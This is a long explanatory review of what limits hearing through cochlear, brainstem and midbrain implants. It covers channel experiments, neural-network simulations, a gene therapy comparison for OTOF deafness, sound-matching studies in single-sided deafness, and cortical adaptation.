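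Implant users with poor speech recognition stopped improving even earlier, at four electrodes. The normal-hearing listeners kept improving up to at least 20 bands, because extra frequency detail helps to separate speech from noise even when it adds little in quiet. Up to seven channels, the best implant users did about as well as normal-hearing listeners with the same number. Those users were therefore probably limited mainly by how few channels the nerve could keep apart, rather than by their brains.

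Later researchers have revised the limit of seven or eight channels upwards. Croghan and colleagues (2017) found that some gains continue past eight channels. Berg and colleagues (2019) tested people whose electrode arrays curve tightly around the core of the cochlea, close to the nerve, and found improvement up to about 16. A higher limit is expected with these arrays because current should spread less when it has less distance to cross to the nerve. The earlier figure reflected the electrodes and processors that people had around 2000, not a fixed limit on electrical hearing.

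### Why results differ so much between users

Kludt and colleagues looked for an explanation in the auditory nerve, which can deteriorate during years of deafness. During surgery, they inserted the electrode array as far as it would go and measured how much current each electrode needed to make the nerve respond. They then pulled the array back slightly, which brought its middle section closer to the nerve, and measured again. They used X-ray images to determine the distances.

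The current needed rose linearly with distance, but the slope differed between patients. These differences could account for up to 67% of the variation in speech scores. The researchers interpret the slope as a sign of how well the nerve cells are working. That is plausible, but they did not independently measure the nerve's condition, and a correlation this strong in 15 ears often shrinks in a larger group.

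Salvago and colleagues found that neither age nor how long people had been deaf predicted scores among their 36 users. Users who had received speech therapy scored higher, but there were only ten of them, and the result barely reached statistical significance in a study that tested many possible predictors.

Listening practice might slightly help the implant users with the worst results. Bogdanov, Mulders and colleagues (2026), in *Using cortical auditory-evoked potential responses to verify the objective benefit*, studied 35 adults who had used an implant for at least a year and still identified fewer than 60% of individual speech sounds. Some of them attended an hour of guided listening practice every week for ten weeks. Afterwards, their speech scores were slightly higher than those of a comparison group who had declined the sessions, though part of the difference could reflect motivation.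 The brain's electrical responses to the implant did not measurably change. Speech recognition improves mainly in the first three months after surgery and usually settles within two years, and these results give little reason to think that ten weeks of practice can alter this pattern much.

### Separating the limits of the signal from the limits of learning

A user's low score could mean that the implant didn't transmit the information or that the user's brain hasn't learned to use it. Nobody can tell these apart just by testing people, because nobody knows when a person has finished learning. Banerjee and colleagues therefore trained artificial neural networks until the networks stopped improving. If a fully trained network still makes an error, the information needed to avoid it is probably missing from the signal or very hard to use.

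They first simulated the implant, following the usual processing steps with 16 bands and 500 pulses a second on each electrode. The simulation then added current spread, converted the resulting field into firing rates, and drew spikes at random from those rates. The currents were the hardest part to set, because there was no listener to say what was comfortably loud. They chose levels at which a simple classifier could tell soft sounds from slightly louder ones about as well as human users can.

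The researchers fed the spikes to one of two kinds of network. One learned from labelled recordings to name the word in the middle of a two-second clip of speech in noise. The other learned to give the direction and height of a sound in a simulated room from the input of two ears. For each task, the researchers tried at least three network designs and averaged the results. They never fitted the networks to human scores, but those given healthy input performed about as well as people with normal hearing.

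After full retraining on implant input, the network's word recognition in quiet was close to normal. In noise it still had the 7.9 dB deficit, about half of it due to current spread, and it located sounds poorly even in quiet. Both shortfalls seem to come from the implant's signal. Poorly chosen current levels worsened performance on both tasks. Networks trained on the three main manufacturers' processing strategies performed almost identically.

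To imitate incomplete learning, the researchers retrained only the later stages of the word network and left the earlier ones as trained on normal hearing. The fewer stages they retrained, the worse the network did. Partly retrained versions matched the wide range of human scores. Since only the best users scored close to the fully retrained network, most users' auditory nerves probably carry usable information that their brains don't extract.

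When learning was limited in this way, networks that had first trained on healthy input did better than networks that had started from random settings. With full retraining, the difference almost vanished. The benefit of earlier training fits the evidence that some people do better with an implant if they could hear before going deaf.

The networks also show why noise vocoding makes implant hearing seem better than it is. Before any retraining, the word network recognized vocoded speech as well as people do, but it recognized almost nothing from implant input. So a new user may struggle less with the coarseness of the sound than with the unfamiliar pattern of neural firing.

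A simulation by Banerjee and colleagues seems to conflict with Kludt and colleagues' findings. Silencing 90% of the simulated nerve fibres together with half of the network's units reduced word recognition only slightly. If that holds for people, the condition of the nerve should matter much less than the surgical measurements suggest. But the simulation silenced fibres at random along the whole cochlea and left the rest working perfectly, whereas real damage can leave whole regions with almost no fibres and make the remaining ones unreliable. Measurements from real nerves deserve more weight on this point, even though they come from only 15 ears, and Banerjee and colleagues themselves call their conclusion about nerve damage suggestive.

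The estimate of what the implant signal can support is more secure than the conclusions about learning. The same network designs reached human performance with healthy input, so poor design probably doesn't explain why they fell short with implant input. The simulated nerve left out the short recovery time that real fibres need after each spike, but this probably matters little at 500 pulses a second. Learning in a listener's brain, however, may not resemble training a network through repeated error corrections, and the networks had no feedback connections.

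### Comparison with gene therapy

Otoferlin is a protein that hair cells need to release their chemical messenger. Children who inherit two faulty copies of its gene, OTOF, are usually born deaf even though their hair cells are intact, because the cells can't pass the signal to the nerve. Doctors can now inject harmless viruses carrying a working copy of the gene into the inner ear. *Restoration, Not Bypass* (Selvasingh and Shinn, 2026) reports that the United States had approved one such treatment, Otarmeni, by July 2026.

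A cochlear implant also works for these children, so doctors can repair the natural synapse in some and bypass it with electrodes in others. If the repair were perfect and the children otherwise alike, the difference in hearing between the two groups would show how much the electrical signal loses.

Cheng and colleagues published the first direct comparison of gene therapy and cochlear implants in *JAMA Neurology* in July 2025. In *Gene Therapy Outperforms Cochlear Implants in Hearing and Speech Outcomes*, Baranwal (2025) reports the main results for the 11 patients who had gene therapy and the 61 who had implants. On a questionnaire about young children's everyday listening, scored out of 40, the median after six months was 31.0 with gene therapy and 23.5 with implants. After a year it was 32.0 and 28.0. Children who had gene therapy in one ear and an implant in the other recognised speech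 in noise better with the treated ear, and they sang in tune more often than children with two implants.

*From Implants to Editing* (Feldman, 2025), an article from the institution of one of the study's authors, presents these results as clear advantages in noise and music. Zeng and colleagues are much more cautious, although one of them, Yilai Shu, led the clinical side of the gene therapy trials. Of the 46 tasks they count in the comparison, gene therapy came out ahead on three at 12 months: detecting everyday sounds, recognising two-syllable words in noise and singing in tune, with p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. With 46 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results.

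The cautious reading is better, but the three results may not be pure luck. They involve words in noise and singing, where current spread and lost pitch information should put implants at a disadvantage, whereas chance results could have appeared anywhere. This pattern is weak evidence for a difference of unknown size.

The choice of patients adds to the uncertainty. The researchers screened 1,568 people to find 72, aged between one and 18, and matched the groups on hearing, speech ability and length of deafness before treatment. Feldman claims this lets them attribute any difference to the treatment. But the study wasn't randomised, and matching can't remove unmeasured differences, such as how much parents talk and practise with a child. The researchers also followed the gene therapy group throughout the year but collected the implant data at a single point.

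Gene therapy often repairs the synapse incompletely, which is the bigger problem with using this comparison to measure what electrodes lose. Zeng and colleagues pooled results from the first published trials. On average, the quietest tone a patient could hear improved from 106 to 53 dB above the normal threshold after six months. That is still a moderate hearing loss, and individual results ranged from 18 dB, which counts as normal, to 108 dB.

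Someone who can hear a tone may still not understand speech. Six months after treatment, one child recognised 74% of one-syllable words in quiet and another recognised 54%. An 11-year-old treated in both ears recognised 2%. That child's average error in locating sounds fell from 93 to 40 degrees, which is still far from normal.

Timing may be part of the problem. When doctors recorded electrical responses along the hearing pathway in another group of treated patients, they found the later response, from the upper brainstem, in all 15 ears, but the first response, from the auditory nerve, in only two. This could mean that the repaired synapses release neurotransmitter too irregularly for the nerve fibres to fire together. Zeng and colleagues predict that treated ears will be better than implants for judging loudness and high pitches, but not necessarily low pitches, which depend on timing.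 They expect implants to convey rapid changes in loudness better, because electrical pulses make the fibres fire in unison.

Gene therapy looks better with longer follow-up. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues reported on 42 people, aged from under one to 32, treated at eight centres. *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction* reports that 43 of the 48 treated ears recovered some hearing. About half of the patients had reached normal levels by the end of the study at two and a half years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Hearing breakthrough holds up* (2026). That was the longest follow-up, so the figure may come from the patients treated earliest. The trial gives good reason to think that the 12-month comparison underestimated what a repaired ear can do, but because it had no implant group, it can't show how much better such an ear would be than an implant.

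Age matters for both gene therapy and cochlear implants. HealthDay's *Gene Cure For Inherited Deafness Effective, Long Lasting, Clinical Trial Finds* (2026) reports that in Jiang and colleagues' gene therapy trial, the youngest patients gained most, and two of the three adults recovered some hearing. An earlier trial had found the largest gains between the ages of five and eight. Neither pattern is firm, because so few patients were treated. University of Cincinnati's *The gene therapy poised to rewrite childhood deafness* (2025) notes that language is easiest to learn before the age of three. A child who waits for gene therapy and responds poorly may therefore lose time when an early implant could have helped. The long-term effect of gene therapy on language is still poorly understood, according to *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*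 (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

We therefore can't yet use gene therapy to measure how much the electrical signal loses. For now, the channel experiments and the neural networks are better guides. They suggest that an implant can supply nearly all the information a listener needs to understand one person in a quiet room, and that failures there have more to do with the user's nerve and brain than with the processor. Even the best users only partly regain the ability to understand speech in noise. Users remain mostly unable to hear melody and tone of voice or to locate sounds accurately, and more practice is unlikely to restore these abilities unless the device sends a better signal.

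## What implant hearing is like and how the brain adapts to it

For a long time, implant users were all deaf in both ears, so they could compare the implant's sound only with a memory of hearing that might be decades old. In 2008, surgeons began giving implants to people with one deaf ear and one normal ear. These people can hear a sentence through the implant and then through the normal ear, and say how the two differ. Some report that speech sounds almost the same in both ears, while others find the implant muffled, metallic or too high.

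### Matching the implant's sound in a normal ear

Michael Dorman of Arizona State University and his colleagues tested fourteen listeners who had an implant in one ear and normal hearing in the other (Dorman, Natale and colleagues, 2020, *Approximations to the Voice of a Cochlear Implant*). A cable carried a sentence such as "The sun is finally shining" straight to the implant, and an earphone then played the same recording to the normal ear. The listener said what was different, and the experimenter altered the earphone's version until the listener called it very close or there was nothing left to try. The experimenter could change the voice's pitch, intonation, formants and the sharpness of its spectral peaks, or add filters and a metallic effect. The listeners then rated the match out of 10, with 10 meaning that the two sounded identical, and the average rating was just under 9.

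The matches listeners chose depended partly on how far the electrodes reached into the cochlea. In a 2022 study, three users of an 18.5-millimetre array gave ratings of 9.7 or higher to matches with formants 100 to 320 Hz too high, a voice pitch 10 to 80 Hz too high, or both. The result sounds a little like Mickey Mouse, a comparison users often make. A short array stops further from the apex, which widens the mismatch between the frequencies it sends and the fibres that receive them.

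Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Close approximations to the sound of a cochlear implant*, turned to users of a 28-millimetre array. From a sample of 30, they picked the ten who had rated their matches at 9.5 or higher. Only one of the ten wanted higher formants. Nine wanted some frequencies filtered out, seven wanted blurred spectral peaks and five wanted flatter intonation. The combinations varied widely, as these four listeners show:

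| Changes to the sound in the normal ear | Match | Speech understood through the implant |
|---|---|---|
| pitch 10 Hz lower, moderate blurring | 10 | 100% (sentences) |
| only 400 to 1,000 Hz kept, intonation halved, pitch 10 Hz lower, moderate blurring | 10 | 90% (sentences) |
| nothing above 3,000 Hz, almost no intonation, a quiet vocoder mixed in | 9.5 | 76% (sentences) |
| nothing below 300 Hz, formants 100 Hz higher, slight blurring | 9.5 | 72% (single words) |

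The second listener's match sounds like a voice through a wall, yet he understood nine out of ten words through the implant. When the researchers tested some of his electrodes one at a time, he matched their pitches to tones from 110 to 3,575 Hz, so he could evidently hear much higher pitches than his match contained. The researchers suggest that the muffling approximates some other abnormality of electrical hearing. So a sound in the normal ear can resemble what a listener hears through the implant without containing the same information.

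### Why noise simulations misled people

Most recordings meant to show what an implant sounds like are vocoded speech, often with noise as the carrier. In 2017, Dorman and colleagues played vocoded speech to people with one normal ear and an implant in the other, who rated how similar it sounded to their implant. The noise version scored less than 2 out of 10, and a version made from pure tones scored 2.9.

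A vocoder keeps the same envelopes as an implant but uses them to control a carrier sound. If the carrier is noise, the recording hisses. The implant's electrodes deliver regular pulses, so there is no reason to expect users to hear a hiss. None of the ten listeners in the 2024 study asked for a noise vocoder, and only one asked for the pure-tone version.

Other groups have found higher ratings for vocoders. In *The sound of a cochlear implant investigated in patients*, ten users gave vocoded speech an average of 6.8, though they rated only the version they had picked as the closest. *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience* (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025) compared ten kinds of altered speech. The best tone vocoder had a median rating of 5.9 and its noise equivalent 3.6, but ordinary speech passed through a simple filter was rated higher, at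 6.7. Noise vocoding is therefore a poor guide to how an implant sounds, though it remains a good way to study how much information speech recognition requires.

### What a close match leaves out

Kopsch and colleagues found each listener's best starting point, then adjusted it further and reached an average rating of 9.7. Their fifteen listeners had used an implant for at least two years. For two of them, the original recording in the normal ear sounded the same as the implant, so it needed no changes.

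The listeners who needed few or no changes recognised only 50 to 85% of single words through the implant, so it would be wrong to conclude that natural hearing had returned for these two people. Some participants said that hearing with the implant felt different and took more concentration. Participants had also seen the test sentences in writing, so they could judge the sound without having to work out the words. The two ears were equivalent for the sound quality of a familiar sentence but clearly not for recognising new words.

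The matches also fitted one sentence better than speech in general. When the researchers applied the same settings to two other sentences spoken by the same person, the average ratings fell to 8.4 and 8.9.

Music is harder still to match. Dennison, Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A digital audio workstation approach for matching the sound quality of speech*, used music-production software with eleven listeners, three of whom wore a hearing aid in the other ear. Ratings averaged 9.3 for speech matches and 6.75 for music matches, but the music ratings varied widely. One man rated both his speech match and his match for a song at 9.5, with only two effects applied to each. Several others heard a single repeated note instead of a melody. Another man, whose surgeons had removed a tumour from his hearing nerve when they put in the implant, rated his music match zero. He also refused to rate some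 speech matches highly, even though they sounded close, because he could understand the words too easily.

These reports have other weaknesses. Listeners alternate between ears, so they need to remember a sound for only a few seconds, but they still have to describe it. Researchers usually offer a list of adjectives and then have to decide which effect corresponds to "muffled" or "tinny". Two of Kopsch and colleagues' listeners knew that their match was imperfect but couldn't say why. Some participants may also raise their ratings to please an experimenter who has spent an hour trying to help.

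Hearing in the comparison ear also varied between listeners and may have changed during the study. Kopsch and colleagues accepted hearing that was normal for a person's age, so some listeners had lost high frequencies in the "normal" ear and might not have noticed if the implant lacked them too. Before the final matching, each listener heard a hundred altered sentences through that ear. The researchers acknowledge that this may have trained the listeners or changed how they heard the sounds.

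*Reduced Cochlear Implant Performance in Listeners with Single-Sided Deafness* (Jeppsen and McMurray, 2025) compared 55 implant users who had one normal ear with 55 people who had two implants and similar experience. Through a single implant, those with a normal ear understood speech less well. They can rely on their normal ear, which probably gives them less reason to learn the implant's signal. About 18% of implant users with one normal ear stop using the device, compared with 6% of those who were deaf in both ears, according to figures that Dennison and colleagues cite.

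### How the sound changes over months and years

The sound of an implant can keep changing after speech scores level off. Dennison and colleagues cite a questionnaire in which ordinary implant users recalled that the device at first sounded "computer-like", "treble-y" or "metallic". After years of use, about two-thirds called it "clear". The answers depend on memory, and "clear" may mean only that a person has stopped noticing the difference.

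In 2007, Reiss and colleagues measured such changes by having patients match the pitch of an electrode to a tone, which they could do because they had short electrode arrays and some natural hearing in the other ear. The researchers tested them at various times from the first day of use to five years later. An electrode's pitch often shifted during the first few years, sometimes by as much as two octaves, and usually towards the frequencies the processor sent to it.

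The innermost electrode of the simulated implant discussed earlier sits where the cochlea's natural frequency is about 360 Hz, but it receives a band centred on 150 Hz. Complete adaptation would lower the pitch it produces from the first frequency to the second.

Adaptation is often incomplete. In *The sound sensation of a pure tone in cochlear implant recipients*, Marozeau, Gnansia and colleagues (2020) asked ten people with one normal ear to adjust a sound in that ear to imitate tones of 250 and 1,050 Hz heard through the implant. Participants did this three months after activation, twelve months after, or both. In one task, they adjusted a mixture of frequencies by choosing the lowest frequency and the spacing of the rest. They chose lower frequencies at twelve months than at three, in line with Reiss and colleagues' findings. But when they matched the implant with a single pure tone,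 few of their choices fell within the band of frequencies that the processor assigns to the electrode.

The same study casts doubt on whether "pitch" is the right word. In the task with mixed frequencies, the frequencies listeners chose for the two electrodes did not differ reliably. In another task, listeners made the sound for the 1,050 Hz tone brighter, with stronger high frequencies. Moving from one electrode to another may therefore sound more like changing instruments than going up a scale. In *The Sound Sensation of Apical Electric Stimulation in Cochlear Implant Recipients*, Lazard, Marozeau and McDermott (2012) had earlier asked five users to imitate the sound of a single electrode. For three of them, the closest match was a mixture of frequencies that were not multiples of one another, as in a bell.

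Some users of short arrays still hear voices as too high after three years. Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023), in *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, had twelve users match electrodes to tones in the normal ear, then changed the processor so that each electrode received the frequencies that matched its perceived pitch. Dennison and colleagues report that this improved the users' subjective experience of hearing. If the users' brains had fully adapted to the old settings, the change should have made that experience worse.

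One man in Dorman and colleagues' 2024 sample seems not to have needed months of adaptation. Only nine of his electrodes were inside the cochlea, and the innermost lay at a place that naturally responds to 957 Hz. He matched the pitch from that electrode to a 109 Hz tone, more than three octaves lower, and said that voices had not sounded too high even when he first used the device. The researchers suggest that he hears pitch from the timing of the pulses rather than from where they stimulate the cochlea, so a low match may not always be a result of learning.

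The four most experienced listeners in Kopsch and colleagues' study, who had used their implants for more than six years, needed the smallest changes to match them. This fits gradual adaptation, but the study compared different people at one time instead of following the same people over time. One of the four wore the implant for only about six minutes a day at the time of the study.

### Children who are born deaf

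A child born deaf has no earlier hearing for an implant to restore. The child's auditory pathway has to develop in response to the implant's electrical pulses, and it develops much better if the pulses start early.

Sharma, Dorman and Spahr (2002) measured how mature the hearing pathway was in 104 children who had been deaf since birth. They timed the first positive wave in the brain's response to speech, which arrives sooner as the pathway matures. Children who had gone without hearing for about three and a half years or less had normal timing for their age within six months of starting to use the implant. Those who had gone without hearing for seven years or more had abnormally late responses, and results were mixed for children between these two groups. A sensitive period is the time when a developing brain is most able to adapt to a type of input.

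Language shows a similar but more gradual effect. Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 children in the United States who received implants before the age of five. Their scores on a language comprehension test rose by 10.4 points a year, about twice the rate predicted from their scores before surgery. Scores rose by a further 1.1 points a year for each year earlier that a child received the implant. After three years, their average score was still below that of hearing children.

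Parents who arrange early surgery may also differ in how much time and money they can devote to speech practice, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of age, though experiments on cats can. Klinke, Kral and colleagues (1999) gave implants to kittens that had been deaf from birth. After months of meaningful sound, the kittens' auditory cortex responded more strongly and over a larger area than that of deaf cats without this experience. In a follow-up, Kral and colleagues (2002) found that the responsive area was substantially smaller in cats that received implants at five or six months old than in cats that received them earlier, even after a similar amount of stimulation.

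Someone who becomes deaf as an adult already has a language and has learned to recognise speech from natural nerve activity. A child who has had an implant since infancy learns language and speech recognition from the artificial signal. The child's success is good evidence that a young brain can learn to hear from an unusual neural code, but not that the implant preserves natural hearing, which the child never had.

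### How the cortex responds to sound and to electricity

If the brain adapted by converting the implant's signal back into the old one, the auditory cortex should eventually respond to an electrode much as it once responded to a tone. The most direct comparison so far is a 2025 rat study by Hight and colleagues, in which a decoder trained on responses to tones failed on responses to the implant. However, the study is better evidence of how the cortex responds before adaptation than after it.

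The researchers anaesthetised seven hearing rats and seven deafened rats with implants, including four that they recorded in both conditions. They reduced each response to a small set of patterns across space and time before decoding it.

The test counted any consistent match between electrodes and tones, even if the tones were not the "correct" ones. For example, the decoder could always guess 4 kHz for one electrode and 8 kHz for the next. Even so, its guesses contained only about 2% of the information needed to identify the electrode when it used slow brain waves, and 0.2% when it used fast ones.

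Neighbouring electrodes did activate neighbouring areas of cortex, and the resulting map ran in the same direction as the map for tones, though less sharply. The researchers argue that the electrical responses must differ in kind from natural activity, because a degraded version of it would have allowed partial decoding. This is plausible but not certain, because even decoders trained and tested on the same kind of stimulus made errors that were, on average, 74 to 91% as large as those from guessing, which leaves little information to transfer.

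Three of the implanted rats had practised a listening task with the device. Their cortical responses did not differ measurably from those of untrained rats, but three animals are too few to rule out an effect. In earlier experiments, the same laboratory had found that training clearly changed how single neurons responded to the implant. Before training, a cell's responses were erratic, and the signals that inhibited the cell did not match those that excited it. After training, the two sets of signals matched across the electrodes.

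In *Electrically evoked mismatch negativity from speech stimuli as an objective measure*, Zhang, Stauga and colleagues (2025) played people a repeated "ba" with an occasional "da" and recorded their brain activity from the scalp. The brains of 23 experienced implant users responded to the change of syllable, but more weakly and later than those of people with normal hearing. Age could explain part of this difference, since the implant users averaged 65 years and the comparison group 24. Among the implant users, those with stronger and faster responses recognised more words.

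### How much is due to the device and how much to the brain

Implant users depend on the device to hear anything and on the brain to interpret its signal as more than meaningless sound. Because both are necessary, performance cannot be divided into a share from the device and a share from the brain. It is more useful to ask how much performance changes when one improves and the other stays the same.

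Rosen, Faulkner and Wilkinson (1999) studied learning in normal-hearing listeners, using a four-band vocoder. When each band was in its natural place, listeners understood 64% of the words in sentences. The researchers then shifted all the bands upwards, as if an implant's electrodes sat 6.5 millimetres too far from the apex of the cochlea. The speech contained the same information, but listeners now understood only 1% of the words. After nine 20-minute practice sessions, they understood 30%, so they had recovered nearly half of what they had lost without any improvement in the signal.

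Implant users have years to learn, but their nerves carry an unfamiliar signal, and audiologists adjust their processors as they learn. Some of their early progress therefore comes from better settings. But for speech in quiet, where the signal already carries nearly enough information, most later improvement probably comes from the brain adapting. Adaptation probably also explains most of the change when voices that first sounded like Mickey Mouse gradually stop sounding that way. Hearing melody depends more on the device, because learning can't supply the missing pitch information.

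## Implants in the brainstem and midbrain for people without a working auditory nerve

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve, so it works only if that nerve still carries signals to the brain. For people without a working nerve, surgeons can put electrodes on the cochlear nucleus in the brainstem, where the nerve ends, or in the inferior colliculus in the midbrain, at least one synapse further on. These devices let most users hear sounds and help them lip-read, but only a minority of adults understand speech by sound alone.

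### Who needs these implants and where the electrodes go

The largest group of candidates have neurofibromatosis type 2 (NF2), a genetic condition that affects about one person in 25,000. Benign tumours grow on the nerves from both ears, and the tumours, radiation or surgery eventually destroy hearing. Wong, Kozin and colleagues (2019), in *Auditory Brainstem Implants*, also list children born without a cochlea or an auditory nerve, people who lost the nerve in a head injury, and people whose cochlea has filled with bone, often after meningitis. The nerve can remain intact when the cochlea fills with bone, as *Anatomical landmarks in auditory brainstem implant surgery* points out, but there may be no room for a cochlear implant.

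In 1979, William House and William Hitselberger gave the first auditory brainstem implant to a 51-year-old woman with NF2 while removing a tumour. It had only one channel, so it couldn't send different frequencies to different places in the brainstem. It still helped her notice sounds and lip-read, and three decades later she was using a newer version every day.

Current models have between 12 and 21 electrodes on a flat paddle a few millimetres long. The surgeon slides the paddle into a recess beside the brainstem without being able to see the nucleus, then sends test pulses and adjusts the position until the brain's electrical responses look right. Some electrodes stimulate neighbouring tissue and cause dizziness, tingling or coughing, so audiologists switch them off. *Effects of stimulus polarity on the local evoked potential* (Schröder, Takanen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which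 only 7.7% of users had no such sensations.

The processor is essentially that of a cochlear implant, which sends the envelope of each frequency band to a different electrode. In natural hearing, cells in the cochlear nucleus receive spikes from the nerve and transform them before passing them on. An electrode on the nucleus makes those cells fire directly, so its pulses partly replace the output the cells would have computed. A true replacement for this stage would calculate that output, but these implants aren't designed to. They are therefore a natural experiment on what happens when the brain gets a simple signal where it normally gets a processed one. The experiment is messy because the patients differ from cochlear implant users in much more than where the signal enters.

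### How much speech brainstem implant users understand

Clinics use closed-set tests, in which the listener picks a word from a short list, and open-set tests, which have no list. In *Prosthetic hearing with ABI in NF-2*, Behr, Schwager and Hofmann reviewed 84 NF2 patients from six centres, 26 of whom (31%) scored above 30% on open-set sentences.

*Ten-year follow-up of auditory brainstem implants* (Veronese, Cambiaghi and colleagues, 2023) reports results from Verona for 15 adults and seven children a decade after activation. Only two of the adults, but four of the children, could repeat at least 60% of words and simple sentences by sound alone. Five of the 22 no longer used the device.

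The benefit is clearest when patients also lip-read. *Audiologic Outcomes with Auditory Brainstem Implantation Including Successful Open Set Speech Perception* (Bennion, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 16 patients could hear sounds and 14 said the implant improved their lip-reading. Seven took a test of one-syllable words and recognised 8% by sound alone, but 26% when they could also see the speaker. Cochlear implant users usually average around 60% by sound alone.

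Patients without tumours seem to do better, though the size of the difference is uncertain. Garcia, Haleem and colleagues pooled 36 studies of 662 tumour patients and 267 others in *Auditory Brainstem Implant Outcomes in Tumor and Nontumor Patients*. The average open-set sentence score was 21.5% for tumour patients and 53.0% for the rest, but tumour patients scored higher on a general scale of everyday listening, 3.1 against 2.3. The researchers concluded that the groups performed similarly on standard tests, and that non-tumour patients did better only on a ranking scale designed for the review. Their caution is reasonable, because average sentence scores depend partly on who takes the test. Clinics often give sentence tests only to people who have already managed easier ones, as Bennion and colleagues did.

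Results in children are more encouraging, but they also vary. Wong and colleagues cite a study of 60 children with severely malformed inner ears, of whom 47% learned to recognise speech in closed-set tests and 20% in open-set tests. *Neural Plasticity and Hearing‐Speech Development in Children with Auditory Brainstem Implants* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 112 children in Shanghai who had been deaf from birth and received implants at an average age of 3.4. The 45 children who had reached the two-year point averaged 4.4 on a listening scale from 0 to 9, where 4 means that a child can tell speech sounds apart and 5 that the child understands common phrases without lip-reading. Children who had surgery before the age of three averaged 5.1, while those who had it later averaged 4.1.

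The Shanghai researchers also recorded brain responses in 22 of the children when a repeated tone changed in pitch. The response more than tripled between three and 18 months after activation. The study had no comparison group, so some of the increase may be ordinary growth. But the increase is consistent with the idea that the cortex can learn to use a signal that enters at the brainstem, much as it learns to use a cochlear implant.

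### The midbrain implant

Surgeons in Hannover tried the inferior colliculus as an implant site because it lies beyond the tissue that tumours and surgery damage, and because its central part has an orderly frequency map. According to *From Physical Replacement to Biological Symbiosis* (2026), this central part consists of parallel layers, each responding to a narrow range of frequencies, whereas the surface of the cochlear nucleus has a much more complicated layout. The implant is a single thin shank with 20 electrodes, and it should pass through the layers in order.

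The midbrain implant proved safe for over six years in the first five patients, all with NF2, and it helped them notice sounds and lip-read. However, *Neural representation in the auditory midbrain of the envelope of vocalizations* reports that their open-set speech understanding stayed well below that of cochlear implant users. It concludes that the implant conveys enough frequency information when the shank lines up with the midbrain layers, but not enough timing information.

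McKay, Lim and Lenarz (2012), in *Temporal Processing in the Auditory System*, used single electrodes to measure how the spacing and duration of pulses affected what three of these patients could hear, then compared the results with those from cochlear implant users. Many such results fit a model in which the brain adds up neural activity over a short sliding window. A longer window blurs rapid changes in loudness.

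For cochlear implant users, the window that fitted best was the same as for people with normal hearing, about 7 milliseconds long. For the two midbrain patients who completed enough tests, it was about 30 and 100 milliseconds. To get a rough idea of the effect, suppose that the window is a plain average over T seconds and that the loudness of a sound fluctuates f times a second. The share of the fluctuation that survives is:

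|sin(πfT)| / (πfT)

At 20 fluctuations a second, a 7-millisecond window preserves 97% of the fluctuation, a 30-millisecond window about half, and a 100-millisecond window none. Speech contains many changes at about this speed, such as when a consonant briefly interrupts a vowel.

McKay and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The brain may do part of this adding up before signals reach the midbrain, so that the implant bypasses that part. Deafness may have altered the mechanism. Or the mechanism may be intact but not respond normally to the implant's pulses.

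*Positron Emission Tomography Imaging Reveals Auditory and Frontal Cortical Regions* found that speech produced little or no activity in the auditory cortex of midbrain implant users with low speech scores. This suggests that much of the signal is lost before it reaches the cortex, and that these patients' difficulties don't come only from having to learn to interpret it.

The table compares the three points of entry.

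| | Auditory nerve | Cochlear nucleus | Inferior colliculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 12 to 22 along the cochlea | 12 to 21 on a surface paddle | 20 on a single shank |
| Frequency map at the electrodes | orderly | no clear order on the surface | orderly, if the shank hits its target |
| Stages before the cortex that the signal skips | none after the nerve | some or all of the nucleus's processing | the nucleus, the superior olive and part of the colliculus |
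| Time window (McKay and colleagues) | about 7 milliseconds | not tested | about 30 and 100 milliseconds |
| Speech in quiet by sound alone | most people deafened as adults | a minority of adults | well below cochlear implant users |

### Why results are poorer than with cochlear implants

Damage from tumours and surgery is an obvious possible explanation for the higher sentence scores of non-tumour patients. But some of these patients may also benefit from a surviving auditory nerve. If someone with a bone-filled cochlea still has the nerve, an electrode paddle on the cochlear nucleus might excite the nerve's endings there, and the nucleus would then get signals from its usual source. That could improve results even if tumours did no harm.

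Other evidence suggests that damage is only part of the problem. Behr and colleagues found no significant effect of tumour size. Some NF2 patients keep a working nerve after surgery and can use a cochlear implant, and Wong and colleagues cite studies in which up to 70 to 85% of these patients recognised open-set speech. They probably had less surgical damage than patients who lost the nerve, but their results show that NF2 itself doesn't prevent good hearing through an implant. The midbrain implant was also a partial test of the damage theory, since its electrodes lie beyond the cochlear nucleus. McKay and colleagues report that midbrain and brainstem implant users benefited about equally, whereas the midbrain group should have done better if damage to the cochlear nucleus were the main obstacle.

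Good electrode placement seems to help a lot, but it does not guarantee success. In the Verona group, tests during surgery suggested that an average of 19 electrodes would work, but only 13 or 14 did once the patients had recovered. Veronese and colleagues estimate that good open-set recognition requires at least 14. Yet the children had fewer working electrodes than the adults and did better, and one woman with 19 could pick the right word from three but did not reach the open-set level.

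The standard implant's stiff, flat paddle also fits poorly on the curved surface of the brainstem. *High-resolution prosthetic hearing with a soft auditory brainstem implant in macaques* describes a flexible array a quarter as thick as the standard one. The array produced clear responses in the brainstem and cortex of two monkeys, and one of them could tell different stimuli apart. Only a human trial can show whether a closer fit improves speech understanding.

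Because the surface of the nucleus has no clear frequency map, engineers tried electrodes that penetrate 1 to 2 millimetres into it, where the map is more orderly. Ten NF2 patients received 8 or 10 of these electrodes alongside the usual surface ones. The penetrating electrodes needed less current and stimulated more selectively, but the patients understood speech no better than people with ordinary brainstem implants. Serious side effects ended the project. The results do not rule out frequency layout as an explanation for poor speech understanding, because fewer than a quarter of the penetrating electrodes produced any sound, leaving the average patient with only about two that worked. The midbrain results are stronger evidence that an orderly map is not enough, because those patients struggled with speech even though the implant seemed able to convey frequency.

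The cochlear nucleus also contains a mixture of cells, and Schröder and colleagues explain that some send excitatory signals onwards while others inhibit their neighbours. Auditory nerve fibres, by contrast, all excite the cells they connect to. A pulse to the nucleus activates any cells within reach, so it may excite and suppress the same pathway at once. Bennion and colleagues cite experiments in mice in which fluctuations in the stimulation were easier to detect when it targeted the ventral rather than the dorsal part of the nucleus. The choice of cells therefore probably matters, although nobody has shown how much of the human shortfall it explains.

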